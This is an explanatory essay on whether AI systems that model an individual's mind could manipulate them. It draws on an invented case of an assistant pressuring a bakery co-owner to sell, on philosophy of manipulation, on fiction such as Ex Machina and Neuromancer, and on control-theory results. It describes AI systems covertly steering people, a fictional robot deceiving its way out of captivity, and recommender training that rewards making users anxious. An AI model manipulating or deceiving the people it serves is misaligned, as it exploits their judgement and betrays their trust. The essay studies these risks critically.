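# Machines that model a person's mind in order to manipulate it

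## What it means to model a person's mind and use the model against them

A machine has a model of a person when it has learned something that lets it predict how that person will think, feel or act. Shopping sites have held simple models for decades, good for guessing the next purchase and little else. Chatbots that keep notes on their users, and language models that researchers supply with one person's writing, have much more information to work from. The worry is that someone with a good enough model of a person could use it to change that person's mind in ways the person would never have agreed to. Philosophers, computer scientists and novelists all write about this worry, but they often mean different things by it.

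In an invented case, an AI assistant sorts the mail of a woman named Dora and has read twelve years of her messages. Dora owns a third of a family bakery. A buyer wants her share, and she has turned him down twice. He now pays the company that runs the assistant to get her signature on a contract. Getting that signature takes four separate pieces of work.

The company first has to collect Dora's messages, the hours at which she wrote them, and a record of which messages she never answered. It then has to learn a model from the data, either by training a program on the messages or by giving them to a language model as background. Either way, the result is a function that takes any message x someone might send her and returns p̂(x), an estimate of the chance that Dora signs after reading x. To search for a message to send, the company uses a program that writes several thousand candidates,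 scores each with p̂ and keeps the best. Dora sees none of the rejects. Finally, the company has to get the message to her from a sender she trusts, at an hour when she reads her mail.

Companies can carry out some of these steps without the others. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said that it had never used the information to target advertisements, but *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) notes that it did not deny that it could. If Facebook's account is right, it did the collection and learning but not the search or delivery. Uber came closer to doing the reverse. *Online Manipulation*, a companion article (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), describes how Uber's app told drivers who were about to stop work that they were, for instance, $10 short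 of making $330. Uber needed hardly any model of the individual driver, because people in general dislike stopping just before a goal and the app only had to know the day's earnings.

The buyer cares about the true chance that Dora signs, but p̂ is only an estimate of it. A program that picks the highest-scoring message out of thousands will tend to pick one that the model overrates, and this problem gets worse as the program tries more candidates. So a model that accurately predicts how Dora responds to ordinary mail may still be wrong about the unusual message that the search picks.

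### The person's picture and the machine's

Psychologists use "mental model" to mean the picture of the world that a person reasons with. Dora's includes what she thinks the bakery is worth, what her late father wanted for it and how far she trusts the buyer's solicitor. The phrase can also mean the machine's picture of the person, here p̂ and whatever produces it. In the attack that people fear, the machine uses its picture of Dora to change how she sees the bakery.

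A mild version of this can happen without an attacker. In the essay *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Blashki (2026), a Melbourne doctor, describes how ChatGPT presented him with a summary of his year that listed 909 conversations and three recurring themes. He accepted it without question, as if it were a considered verdict on him and not a pattern extracted from his chats. This is one man's anecdote, but it shows one way people can come to see themselves as a machine describes them.

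Predicting Dora's replies is the least ambitious use of a model of her. A program could learn that she says yes on Fridays and no on Mondays without representing why. Deconstructing her reasoning is harder, because it means finding the beliefs and associations behind her refusal, perhaps the low price, her father's wishes, or the solicitor. One way is to change one item at a time in the model's input and see whether the predicted answer changes. But this tests Dora's reasoning only indirectly, through the model. Two models can predict her past replies equally well and still give different predictions for a different solicitor, because nothing in twelve years of messages shows her dealing with the buyer through anyone else.

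To say that a message overrides her is a much stronger claim still. It means the influence is so strong that her own reasoning no longer makes a difference to the outcome. A rough test is to imagine that her accountant rings as she picks up the pen and tells her the share is worth double. If she would put the pen down, the message may have misled her or worn her down, but it has not overridden her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) draws a similar line between ordinary manipulation, such as flattery and guilt trips, and "global manipulation", the wholesale reprogramming of a mind that philosophers imagine in debates about free will. According to the same entry, popular accounts of hypnosis and subliminal advertising, the stock examples of influence that bypasses reasoning altogether, almost certainly exaggerate what those techniques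 can do.

It also matters whose data went into the model. A population model is built from data on many people and describes Dora only as far as she resembles them. That is enough to exploit biases most people share, such as anchoring, the pull that the first number mentioned has on later estimates. A digital twin is a model of one named individual, usually a language model supplied with that person's answers, writing or history. The buyer would want a twin to find what Susser and colleagues call person-specific vulnerabilities: the fears, hopes and money troubles that Dora does not share with her neighbours. In practice, a twin is still partly a population model, because the underlying language model learned from a great many other people. Where Dora's messages contain nothing on a point, the twin will rely on what people like her tend to do. Researchers have to measure how closely twins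 match their originals.

### Rehearsing on a copy

Researchers have written about practising on a model of someone before meeting the real person. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from one person's data in some domain and can simulate that person in new situations there. Unlike a deepfake, which is typically a fixed recording, it responds to whatever comes next. McIlroy-Young recounts in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models* that the work grew out of chess, where his group had trained networks to predict the moves of particular players. When they prepared to release the networks, they found no guidance on how to handle such models and no established name for them.

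The paper defines four roles: the target is the person being simulated, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it, and the interactor is whoever deals with it. In the bakery case, Dora is the target and the company is both creator and operator. The interactor is the search program, so Dora never meets her own copy. The assistant that writes to her is not a mimetic model of her. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe personalisation as a kind of "mirror image" of mimicry, because a personalised system tries to respond well to a user, while a mimetic model responds in the user's place. A scheme like the buyer's could combine the two by practising on a copy of Dora and using the results to teach the sender what to write.

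The paper's main examples are less sinister. A job applicant tries a boastful style on a copy of the interviewer, then a modest one, and learns along the way that the interviewer has two dogs and went through a difficult divorce. A chess player sets a superhuman engine against a copy of next week's opponent to find weaknesses that no person would have thought to test. The paper's concern is that rehearsing on a copy removes two limits of ordinary life. People normally get few tries at a conversation that matters, and they usually have to reveal something in return for learning intimate things about someone.

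It is unclear how much such a model would help a manipulator. Even for chess, the paper calls it an open empirical question whether playing against a copy of an opponent works better than studying the opponent's old games, and it presents scenarios but no experiment on manipulation. It uses "fidelity" to mean how accurately a model matches its target's behaviour, which is easy to confuse with how convincing the model is to other people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute page describes a chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, made with his permission. Survey participants had to pick his real answer out from four of the chatbot's, and succeeded 1.2 times in five, where guessing would give one. Experts on Dennett succeeded about half the time. This result measures whether readers could tell the answers apart, not whether Dennett would have given the chatbot's answers, which is what matters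 to someone who wants to predict him.

### When influence counts as manipulation

Suppose the search finds two messages that work on Dora. The first is a short, entirely truthful note about the bakery's falling sales, which the assistant sends on an evening when she has quarrelled with her brother, a co-owner, because p̂ is much higher when she is angry with him. The second is a daily reminder, sent openly in the buyer's name, that her hesitation is costing the staff a pay rise and that the whole family is waiting for her.

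Neither looks like persuasion, which Susser and colleagues describe as offering someone reasons she can think about and evaluate. They describe coercion as narrowing someone's options until only one is rational, but Dora can still say no. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which means intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The timed note fits this definition because, although every word in it is true, Dora cannot see why it came that evening.

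The daily reminders are the difficult case because nothing about them is hidden. Susser and colleagues answer that open guilt-tripping is usually a failed attempt at manipulation, since people who know about an influence weigh it along with everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. The objection seems right, because Dora might sign just to stop the reminders even though she knows what the buyer is doing to her.

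The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses on what the influence does to the person. In his 1996 account, manipulation is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something of little relevance, and an emotion if it does not fit the situation. The reminders count as manipulation if they produce more guilt than the facts warrant, whether or not they are hidden. The timed note also counts, because anger at a brother has no bearing on what a bakery is worth. Plain nagging fits less well, since it need not leave the person with a false belief or misplaced feeling. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) widens the definition to any influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. One such mistake is giving in against one's own better judgement,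 but it is not yet clear whether other philosophers will accept that pressure works by introducing a mistake.

Noggle's 1996 definition raises a further problem when the influencer is a machine, because it counts a state as faulty if the manipulator regards it as faulty. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) classes the definition as influencer-centered for this reason. But the buyer never saw either message, and it is doubtful that the assistant regards anything as faulty in the sense the definition requires. Other philosophers avoid this problem by using an objective standard, but then someone has to decide what Dora ought to have felt.

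*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was written about machines, particularly those that learn to manipulate without anyone having asked them to. Instead of giving one definition, it describes four axes, including incentive, intent and covertness. An incentive exists if influencing the person raises the reward a system receives in training. If the company rewards the assistant for signatures, the assistant has this incentive, because its messages earn reward through their effect on Dora's state of mind. A system may not act on an incentive, so intent is a separate axis. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This assumes nothing about consciousness, and the search over candidate messages would satisfy it. Covertness is the degree to which Dora is unaware of how the system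 is trying to change her.

Harm is an awkward criterion for manipulation. One proposed measure compares how Dora fares with how she would have fared had the assistant left her alone. If the bakery goes under next year, selling may have left her better off, and by that measure she suffered no harm. She could still reasonably object to how the company got her signature.

Carroll and colleagues also think covertness is probably a precondition for manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about the influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, and that one who knows and does not agree is being coerced. Neither description fits the reminders well, because Dora knows about them and resents them but can refuse them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies several of these axes to European law, treats covertness only as a good proxy for manipulation that sometimes misleads. The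 hidden-influence view is still in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. On that definition, the timed note would stop being manipulation if the assistant told Dora that it worked for the buyer, but it would still be manipulation on Susser and colleagues' definition because the reason for the timing would still be hidden.

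It seems better to leave secrecy out of the core of the definition. Manipulation is then influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits its weaknesses, while persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Some cases are hard to classify (gruesome pictures on cigarette packets are a standard example), but this definition covers both of Dora's messages. It doesn't settle how much damage either message does. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically.

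### What each kind of evidence can show

Showing that the buyer's scheme is a real danger requires evidence that the model of Dora is good, that it achieves something a skilled letter-writer could not achieve without it, and that the resulting influence bypasses her judgement. No single kind of evidence bears on all three claims.

Novels and films show what people fear, and some work out a mechanism in useful detail. But a story is no evidence that the mechanism would work, because its author decides whether it does. Philosophical and mathematical arguments can show that one claim does not follow from another, for example that the power to predict someone does not by itself bring the power to control them. But they cannot establish how large an effect is, such as whether using the model raises the chance that a person signs a document by one percentage point or by forty.

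Studies of how well machines imitate people test only the learning step. Researchers compare a model's predictions with what the person did, often on survey questions or in games. A high score is only weak evidence that the model can predict how the person would respond to messages unlike any they have received, and a search for manipulative messages is likely to produce such messages.

The best evidence of what a model of a person's mind adds is a controlled experiment in which some participants get a message fitted to them and the others get an equally good message fitted to nobody. If the others got no message, the result would show only that messages work. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses belief shift to measure the effect of manipulation, but good arguments shift beliefs too, so even with the right control group, researchers have to look at how the message worked to tell the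 two apart. Experiments also tend to be short, and ethics rules keep the stakes low.

Reports from systems in use have the opposite strengths, since they cover real people making decisions about money or health over months of contact. A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote to someone, but not what that person would have believed without it. These cases also become public because something went badly wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. The companies that run the systems could answer some of these questions from their own records, but they rarely let outsiders look because the findings might embarrass them, as Carroll and colleagues observe of recommender systems.

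## How novels, films and games depict it

Stories about mind control are much older than computers. Greek myth has love potions and the song of the sirens, and nineteenth-century novels such as *Trilby* and *Dracula* made hypnosis popular. In much of this fiction the method works on anybody, so the manipulator has little need to find out what the victim is like. Aldous Huxley used a drug in *Brave New World*, the Strugatsky brothers used a ray in *Prisoners of Power*, and John Brunner used irresistible pheromones in *Children of the Thunder*.

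A story about a machine that studies one person before acting needs a more elaborate plot. The company in Dora's case had to work to gather data, build a model, search for an approach and deliver it, but a novelist can make any of these steps effortless. The machine can have complete data, a perfectly accurate model, unlimited rehearsals, or a victim who cannot leave.

### Borrowed faces and a rebuilt colonel

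In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), an artificial intelligence called Wintermute is one half of a larger mind. It wants to merge with the other half, but legal restrictions on such programs prevent it from doing so without human help. It therefore has a team of criminals assembled, including a hacker named Case, and has to keep them working.

Wintermute manipulates Case partly by speaking to him as people he knows. LitCharts' *Neuromancer*, a study guide, describes their first long conversation. Case blacks out while investigating Wintermute and seems to wake in Chiba City, where he used to live, and meets Linda Lee, his murdered girlfriend. The scene soon falls apart, and Wintermute returns as Julius Deane, an old associate. It apologises for using Linda, who it says was too emotionally charged to talk through, and explains that it is making everything out of Case's memories.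 Even with those memories, it chose the wrong person first. Case ends the conversation by shooting Deane in the mouth. Wintermute also needs personality models, or "templates", to speak to people at all, according to George Mason University's *Neuromancer Part 4*, a set of course notes.

Wintermute later appears as another acquaintance, the Finn, and Case asks whether it can read his mind. It answers that it can access his memory but not his mind. It then holds up a charred wasps' nest from one of Case's dreams, admits that it caused the dream, and compares the nest to the Tessier-Ashpools, the family that created it. According to LitCharts, Wintermute has to guess people's thoughts from memories and personality profiles, and it chose this memory to redirect Case's hatred from itself to the family. The trick resembles the timed note to Dora, since both use a feeling the person already has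 to influence a decision unrelated to that feeling. The influence is no longer hidden once Wintermute explains the dream, but it may still count as manipulation on Noggle's account, because a wasps' nest is a poor reason to hate a family.

Gibson makes it hard to tell how much the dream achieves. Armitage, who recruits the team for Wintermute, has put sacs of slow poison in Case's body and will disarm them only when the job is done. Fear of the poison could keep Case working even if Wintermute knew nothing about his memories. Case considers backing out at one point, and LitCharts reads him as continuing out of curiosity and love of the work, not because of Wintermute's manipulations. *Nothing but Component Parts?* (White, 2005) quotes a passage in which Wintermute tells Case that planning is not its basic mode and that it improvises.

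Wintermute does something far more drastic to Armitage. He was once Colonel Willis Corto, the only survivor of a failed military mission, who broke down after learning that his own government had known the mission would probably fail. According to the William Gibson Wiki, a fan site, Wintermute built the Armitage personality through an experimental "computer-mediated psychotherapy". It used Corto's obsessions with the mission, the betrayal and the Congressional hearings that followed. This is the closest the novel comes to override, because Corto's thoughts seem to make no difference while Armitage is in charge. In *Neuromancer Discussion Questions & Issues*, Taciuch highlights Case's question about where Corto has been all that time.

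Wintermute warns Case that the new Armitage personality will soon break down, and under the stress of the mission it does. Corto resurfaces, relives the old battle and tries to get away in an escape pod, and Wintermute kills him by launching it with a hatch open. Wintermute either could not prevent the collapse or did not care to. Even its temporary success with Corto depended on his having already broken down and being in treatment at the time.

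Wintermute's other half, an AI that shares the novel's name, Neuromancer, has more trouble with its copies of people. It traps Case in a simulated world with a copy of Linda Lee and urges him to stay with her, but he refuses and escapes. Taciuch points out that Neuromancer doesn't know this Linda's thoughts and cannot stop her from running off into the water. He contrasts her with the stored personality of Case's dead mentor, which is essentially a recording. If he is right, a copy that is alive enough to pass for a person may be no easier to control than that person.

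### Choosing the victim first

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the head of a search-engine company, looks for a man who will fall for a robot named Ava. Caleb, one of his programmers, believes he has won a contest to spend a week at Nathan's remote house and judge whether Ava has a mind. The real test is whether Ava can get him to help her escape. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, *Ex Machina (2014)*, Nathan admits that he chose Caleb based on Caleb's internet searches, which showed a good kid with a moral compass and, as Caleb realises, no family or girlfriend. Caleb then asks whether Nathan based Ava's face on his pornography profile, and Nathan more or less concedes that he did.

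Nathan already has his message, a prisoner's plea for help, and searches his staff for the person most likely to respond, whereas the buyer in Dora's case starts with a person and searches for a message. *Old Answers to New Questions* (Roess, 2016) explains why he has to be selective. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, feelings of empathy lead some people, but not all, to act against their own interests. Choosing a person also takes a simpler model than choosing a message, because Nathan only has to rank his employees by how lonely and soft-hearted they are, without predicting how any of them would react to a particular sentence.

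Roess argues that personality profiling leaves most people far more open to manipulation than exposing damaging facts about them does. His examples are companies that try to identify newly pregnant women and influential social media users. These examples show that companies think profiles are worth paying for, but not how much more easily a company can manipulate someone once it has one.

The film also makes something like a distinction between modelling a population and modelling one person. Murphy, in *Through the Looking Glass*, calls the two kinds of data big data and small data. The big data came from the cameras and microphones of the world's mobile phones, which Nathan secretly switched on to teach Ava to read and imitate faces. The small data are Caleb's own searches and the recordings from his devices. Nathan boasts that search engines are a map of "how people were thinking", while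 others saw only what they were thinking. If he were right, search records would reveal how a person reasons, which is much harder to find out than what the person wants. But he learns ordinary things about Caleb, namely that he is lonely and decent and likes a certain kind of face.

Ava learns more about Caleb by talking to him. In one session she asks for his favourite colour, he answers red, and she tells him that he is lying. When he asks for the true answer, she does not know it, because his expressions show her only that what he said is false. She can also cause power cuts that disable Nathan's cameras, and during them she warns Caleb about Nathan and tells him that she wants to be with him. Grantland's *Faces in the Crowd* interprets her girlish manner as a tactic for destabilising Caleb and distracting him from his task. By the end of the week he is cutting open his own arm to look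 for circuitry, though discovering Nathan's earlier robots probably contributed as much to this as Ava's manner did.

Critics differ a little on how much of this is fraud. The SF Encyclopedia describes the film as the story of how Ava learns to escape by duping an infatuated man, while Murphy says she is at least partly manipulating him. Murphy's more cautious reading seems better, because Ava's plea is largely true. Nathan does intend to wipe her memory, and a decent person might help a prisoner for that reason alone. Ava's face is a clearer case of exploiting a weakness, since finding someone attractive is no reason to trust her. But nobody in the film can know how much her face influenced Caleb. To find out, Nathan would have had to test a robot with an ordinary face on other men like Caleb, and he ran the test only once.

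Nathan also misjudges Caleb when it matters most. He learns through a hidden camera that Caleb plans to reprogram the locks that night, and tells him that Ava may only be pretending to like him, a warning much like the accountant's call to Dora. The warning comes too late, because Caleb had suspected that Nathan was watching and had reprogrammed the locks the day before. Ava gets out, kills Nathan and leaves Caleb trapped in the house. Roess finds it implausible that Ava would abandon her only ally, because a machine that clever would know that cooperation usually works better than exploitation in the long run.

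Murphy compares Nathan's methods with those of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of using data on up to 87 million Facebook users without their consent. The firm had claimed it could use psychological profiles to target advertisements. After the scandal broke in 2018, a spokesperson said the data were "virtually useless" for such profiling and barely better than guessing. Both claims served the firm's interests, first in selling its services and then in defending itself, so neither is good evidence of what the profiles could do.

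### Questioning the copy

In "White Christmas" (2014), an episode of Charlie Brooker's television series *Black Mirror*, a device called a cookie holds a digital copy of a person. Joe has killed his former fiancée's father and will not talk to the police, so they have a copy of him placed in a simulated cabin with Matt, whose old job was training such copies for work. The copy does not know it is a copy and believes the two men have lived there for five years. On Christmas Day, Matt tells stories from his own past until the copy confesses in return. As the online magazine Reactor recounts, the confession leaves the real Joe facing life in prison.

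The real Joe still refuses to speak, but his refusal no longer matters because the police can get the information from his copy. They don't need Joe to do anything, so they can skip the delivery step. The buyer could use a copy of Dora in the same way, to find out the lowest price she would accept. In an American court, a defence lawyer might argue that the copy counts as Joe himself, so the police should have warned it of its right to silence, or that it counts as his private papers.

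The scheme works only because the copy is so good. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Mind Crimes* (2017) takes the cookie to be a copy of a real sentient being, with that being's memories and capacity to suffer. Such a copy remembers the killing because Joe does. A digital twin made from Joe's messages would have no memory of it, so if the messages did not mention the killing, the twin would have to guess and might confess to a murder he did not commit. A twin that got nineteen out of twenty of Joe's answers right would be excellent for guessing which advertisement he would like, but it could still be wrong about the one answer the police want.

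Matt uses a cruder method on the copy of a woman named Greta, who wants it to run her household. According to Reactor, the copy is ideal for the job because it knows exactly how she likes everything. When it refuses to work, Matt speeds up its simulation so that it lives through six months in a few seconds of his time, and it gives in. This is closer to coercion than to manipulation, because the copy knows what Matt is doing to it and has only one bearable option left. He deceives Joe's copy instead, since the confession depends on that copy not knowing where it is.

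In both cases a human does the talking, while the technology supplies the copy and controls how fast time passes for it. Earlier in the episode, Matt works without a copy. He watches through an implant in the eyes of a shy man named Harry and tells him what to say at a party. A woman named Jennifer notices Harry talking to people she can't see, assumes he hears voices as she does, and poisons him and herself. Matt can see and hear everything Harry can, but he still misjudges her. A copy of Jennifer might have warned him, but only if he had thought to test that conversation on it first.

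### Splitting a crowd without knowing anyone in it

In Scott Alexander's short story *Sort by Controversial*, a company trains a neural network to predict how controversial posts will be on Reddit, a large discussion site that lets users sort posts by this measure. The network does not model any individual. In the story's opening, in a recording that Alexander (2021) authorised, a programmer named Shiri tests the network on an archive of 1.7 billion comments. It produces inflammatory scenarios about American politics. The staff then test it on themselves.

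In a story excerpted on Boing Boing, a network produces a statement about the staff's own software. The narrator and a colleague, Blake, think it is plainly wrong, while Shiri and another colleague, David, insist it had been the plan all along. The argument gets so bad that they have to take it to their boss. The story calls such a sentence a "Scissor statement". The term has since spread to the forum LessWrong, which defines it as a sentence selected to cause incendiary disagreement.

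A program needs to know little about people to find a sentence that divides them. Suppose a share q of readers would agree with the sentence. The chance that two readers picked at random disagree with each other is 2q(1 − q), which is highest, at one half, when q is one half. A program could therefore look for sentences that split people evenly and that both sides care about, without knowing which side Blake would take. Four people picked at random would all take the same side of an evenly split question only one time in eight. It is harder to believe that the four programmers feel so strongly, because Alexander has to assume that a network can find a sentence about software design that colleagues cannot discuss calmly.

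A scissor statement would also be of little use to the buyer. It starts quarrels but doesn't move anyone towards a chosen view, so it might turn Dora against her brother without getting her to sign. But the people it affects pass it on themselves. Someone who reads the sentence alone on a list finds it trivially true or false, and it does no harm until they discuss it with somebody else.

Alexander's narrator also rejects the obvious defence of knowing about such statements and refusing to be drawn in. In a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *Sort By Controversial* (2019), he asks how people who give this advice can be sure that there is no issue on which their opponents really would deserve to be destroyed. To someone caught in the argument, the anger feels like an accurate judgement of the other side. This challenges the view of Susser and colleagues that people who know about an influence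 will weigh it along with everything else. The story gives no evidence for this, but researchers could test it by warning only some participants about a divisive statement before they discuss it.

### What each plot gets for free

In all three works about individuals, the victim can't easily leave. Case has poison in his body, Caleb is at a remote house for a week, and Joe's copy exists only inside a simulation. Captivity alone gives a manipulator time and attention that someone writing to Dora would have to earn, so these plots probably make the model of the person look more powerful than it would be if the victim were free to leave.

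None of the three makes much use of rehearsal. Nobody tries a thousand openings on Joe's copy and keeps the one that works, even though a computer could do this more easily than almost anything else in the episode. This may be because a single conversation makes a better scene than a thousand failed ones. As a result, these works offer little insight into the rehearsals that worried McIlroy-Young and colleagues.

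| Work and victim | Complete data | Perfect fidelity | Unlimited rehearsals | Victim who cannot leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neuromancer*, Case | Nearly: his memories and a profile | No: Wintermute cannot read his thoughts | No: it improvises | Yes: poison in his body |
| *Neuromancer*, Corto | Probably, through his therapy | No: the new personality collapses | No | Yes, while he is a patient |
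| *Ex Machina*, Caleb | Nearly: searches, devices and cameras | No: Nathan foresees that he will help, but not when | No: one week of interviews | Yes, for the week |
| "White Christmas", Joe | Yes: all his memories | Yes | No: one long conversation | Yes: the copy is in a simulation |
| *Sort by Controversial*, the programmers | No: many comments, but no individual profiles | Only for what divides people | Possibly: the network can keep producing statements | No |

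## Does steering a mind require a model of it?

In *Ex Machina* and "White Christmas", someone deliberately builds or uses a model of the victim. Several results in control theory and computer science suggest that such a model could also arise without anyone deciding to build it, because a machine can't steer a complicated system well without learning how it behaves. If that is true of people, a company that trains an assistant only to get signatures would also end up with a model of Dora. The best-known of these results proves much less than its title suggests, and the stronger ones rest on assumptions that may not hold for people.

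### The good regulator theorem

The oldest result comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) uses "regulator" to mean anything that keeps outcomes good or steady despite disturbances. One of its examples is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The hunter's brain has to compensate for changes in the bird's angle, the wind and the light.

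Write s for an event in the system, r for the regulator's response and z for the outcome, which r and s jointly determine through a function z = ψ(r, s). A regulator is then a set of probabilities p(r | s), one for each response to each event. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that keeps entropy as low as possible is a mapping h: S → R, meaning it makes one fixed response to each event.

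To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the event s with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes more unequal in frequency, would lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Every response an optimal regulator makes to s must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping just one response for each event gives h.

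For Dora, h could be a table that says to send the note about falling sales if she has quarrelled with her brother, and otherwise to send nothing. Conant and Ashby call this a model because h maps the system's events to the regulator's actions. But most people would expect a model of Dora to predict something, and the table doesn't include the chance that she signs. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that h can be a constant function, which gives the same response to every event. If the same daily reminder worked on Dora in every mood, a program that could send only that reminder would count as a model of her.

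Entropy is also a flawed measure of success, because any steady outcome scores well whether or not anyone wants it. An assistant so irritating that Dora always refuses achieves H(Z) = 0.

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex. They also noted that almost any claim of this kind could be made true by adjusting the definitions. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator, but the model in that version may be trivial and is partly an observer's way of describing the machine. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds the original theorem of little direct use for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice. So the theorem gives no reason to think that a successful manipulator has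 a detailed model of its victim.

### What a machine must learn to pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reach a stronger conclusion by requiring more of the agent. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities P, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their agent must pursue goals with several ordered steps, such as getting Dora to open a message, then reply, then agree to a meeting. A goal's depth, n, is its number of steps. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

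The theorem states that anyone who can see which action such an agent chooses for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method works like offering someone a choice of bets. Suppose the buyer wants to know how often Dora answers messages sent on a Friday. He gives the assistant a goal that it can satisfy either by her answering at most r of 20 such messages or by her answering more than r. A good assistant pursues whichever outcome is more likely, and the buyer designs the goal so that the assistant's choice of action reveals which one it is pursuing. As r increases, the assistant switches from "more than r" to "at most r" once r reaches the median number of answers. If it switches at r = 6, the chance that Dora answers a Friday message is about 0.3. The buyer can work out this number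 from the assistant's behaviour even if nobody trained it to estimate how often she replies.

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.34 at depth 5, about 0.10 at depth 50 and 0.03 at depth 500. So an agent that can carry out long plans must have learned accurate probabilities for common events, but it can still be badly wrong about rare ones. If Dora would react in a certain way only one time in a hundred, the allowed error at depth 50 is about 0.02, twice the true probability.

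Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging for the method, but the environment was far simpler than a person.

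According to Richens and colleagues, an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Suppose that Dora's quarrels with her brother and her doubts about the bakery always occur on the same evenings. The transition probabilities may be the same whichever causes the other, and an assistant could pursue any goal without knowing which does. But if her brother moved abroad and the quarrels stopped, the assistant would need to know which causes which to predict whether her doubts would stop too. An assistant therefore needs to be able to predict Dora to pursue many goals in an unchanging situation, but it needs something closer to deconstructing her reasoning to cope with new situations.

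### A person as the environment

The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the state in full, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. Dora's case does not meet most of these conditions. The assistant sees her messages but not her mood, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about variables hidden from it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to environments that the agent sees only in part.

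The other difficulties would remain. Dora's reactions change over time, so the tenth reminder does not affect her as the first did. One could treat everything she has already received as part of her state, but then she would never return to an earlier state, and the proof depends on repeating the same action in the same state many times. Some changes in her are also irreversible, such as signing the contract or learning that the assistant works for the buyer.

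The theorem also does not cover a system with a single narrow goal, such as getting clicks. It fits a general assistant better, which might have to teach, negotiate, console and sell. Richens and colleagues also draw a more reassuring conclusion, that nothing guarantees an agent will succeed at long tasks in an environment whose workings it cannot learn. If Dora is very hard to model, no machine can reliably steer her towards a wide range of distant goals.

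Language models probably acquire models of people in another way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a program has to represent people's beliefs and desires to predict text about them. In the paper's example, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a language model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. If this is right, the buyer's assistant already had a general model of how people think before the company gave it anything to sell. But that is a population model, and the argument does not establish how well it would predict Dora.

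### Why training rewards changing people

Whether a machine uses what it has learned to influence people depends on what its training rewards. Suppose a news app shows Dora one story a day and earns one point whenever she clicks. She clicks on a story about baking with probability 0.6 and on an alarming story about bankrupt family firms with probability 0.4. But once she has seen an alarming headline, she starts to worry, and the next day she clicks on alarming stories with probability 0.9. Her interest in baking stays the same.

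| Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Baking | Baking | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Baking | Alarm | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| Alarm | Baking | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 |
| Alarm | Alarm | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 |

An app that maximises today's clicks shows baking, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. An app that maximises clicks over both days makes Dora anxious first, giving up 0.2 of a click today to gain 0.3 tomorrow. If it discounts tomorrow's clicks by a factor γ, it still does this whenever 0.3γ is more than 0.2, which means γ is above two-thirds. Over ten days the alarming stories get 8.5 clicks and the baking stories get 6. Nobody at the company has asked for an anxious customer, but a click adds the same reward whether the app got it by serving Dora or by changing her.

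*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) connects this incentive to auto-induced distributional shift, a term Krueger and colleagues (2020) used for a system changing the data it will later receive. It also cites a 2022 paper by Carroll and others as empirical evidence of such incentives in recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people next.

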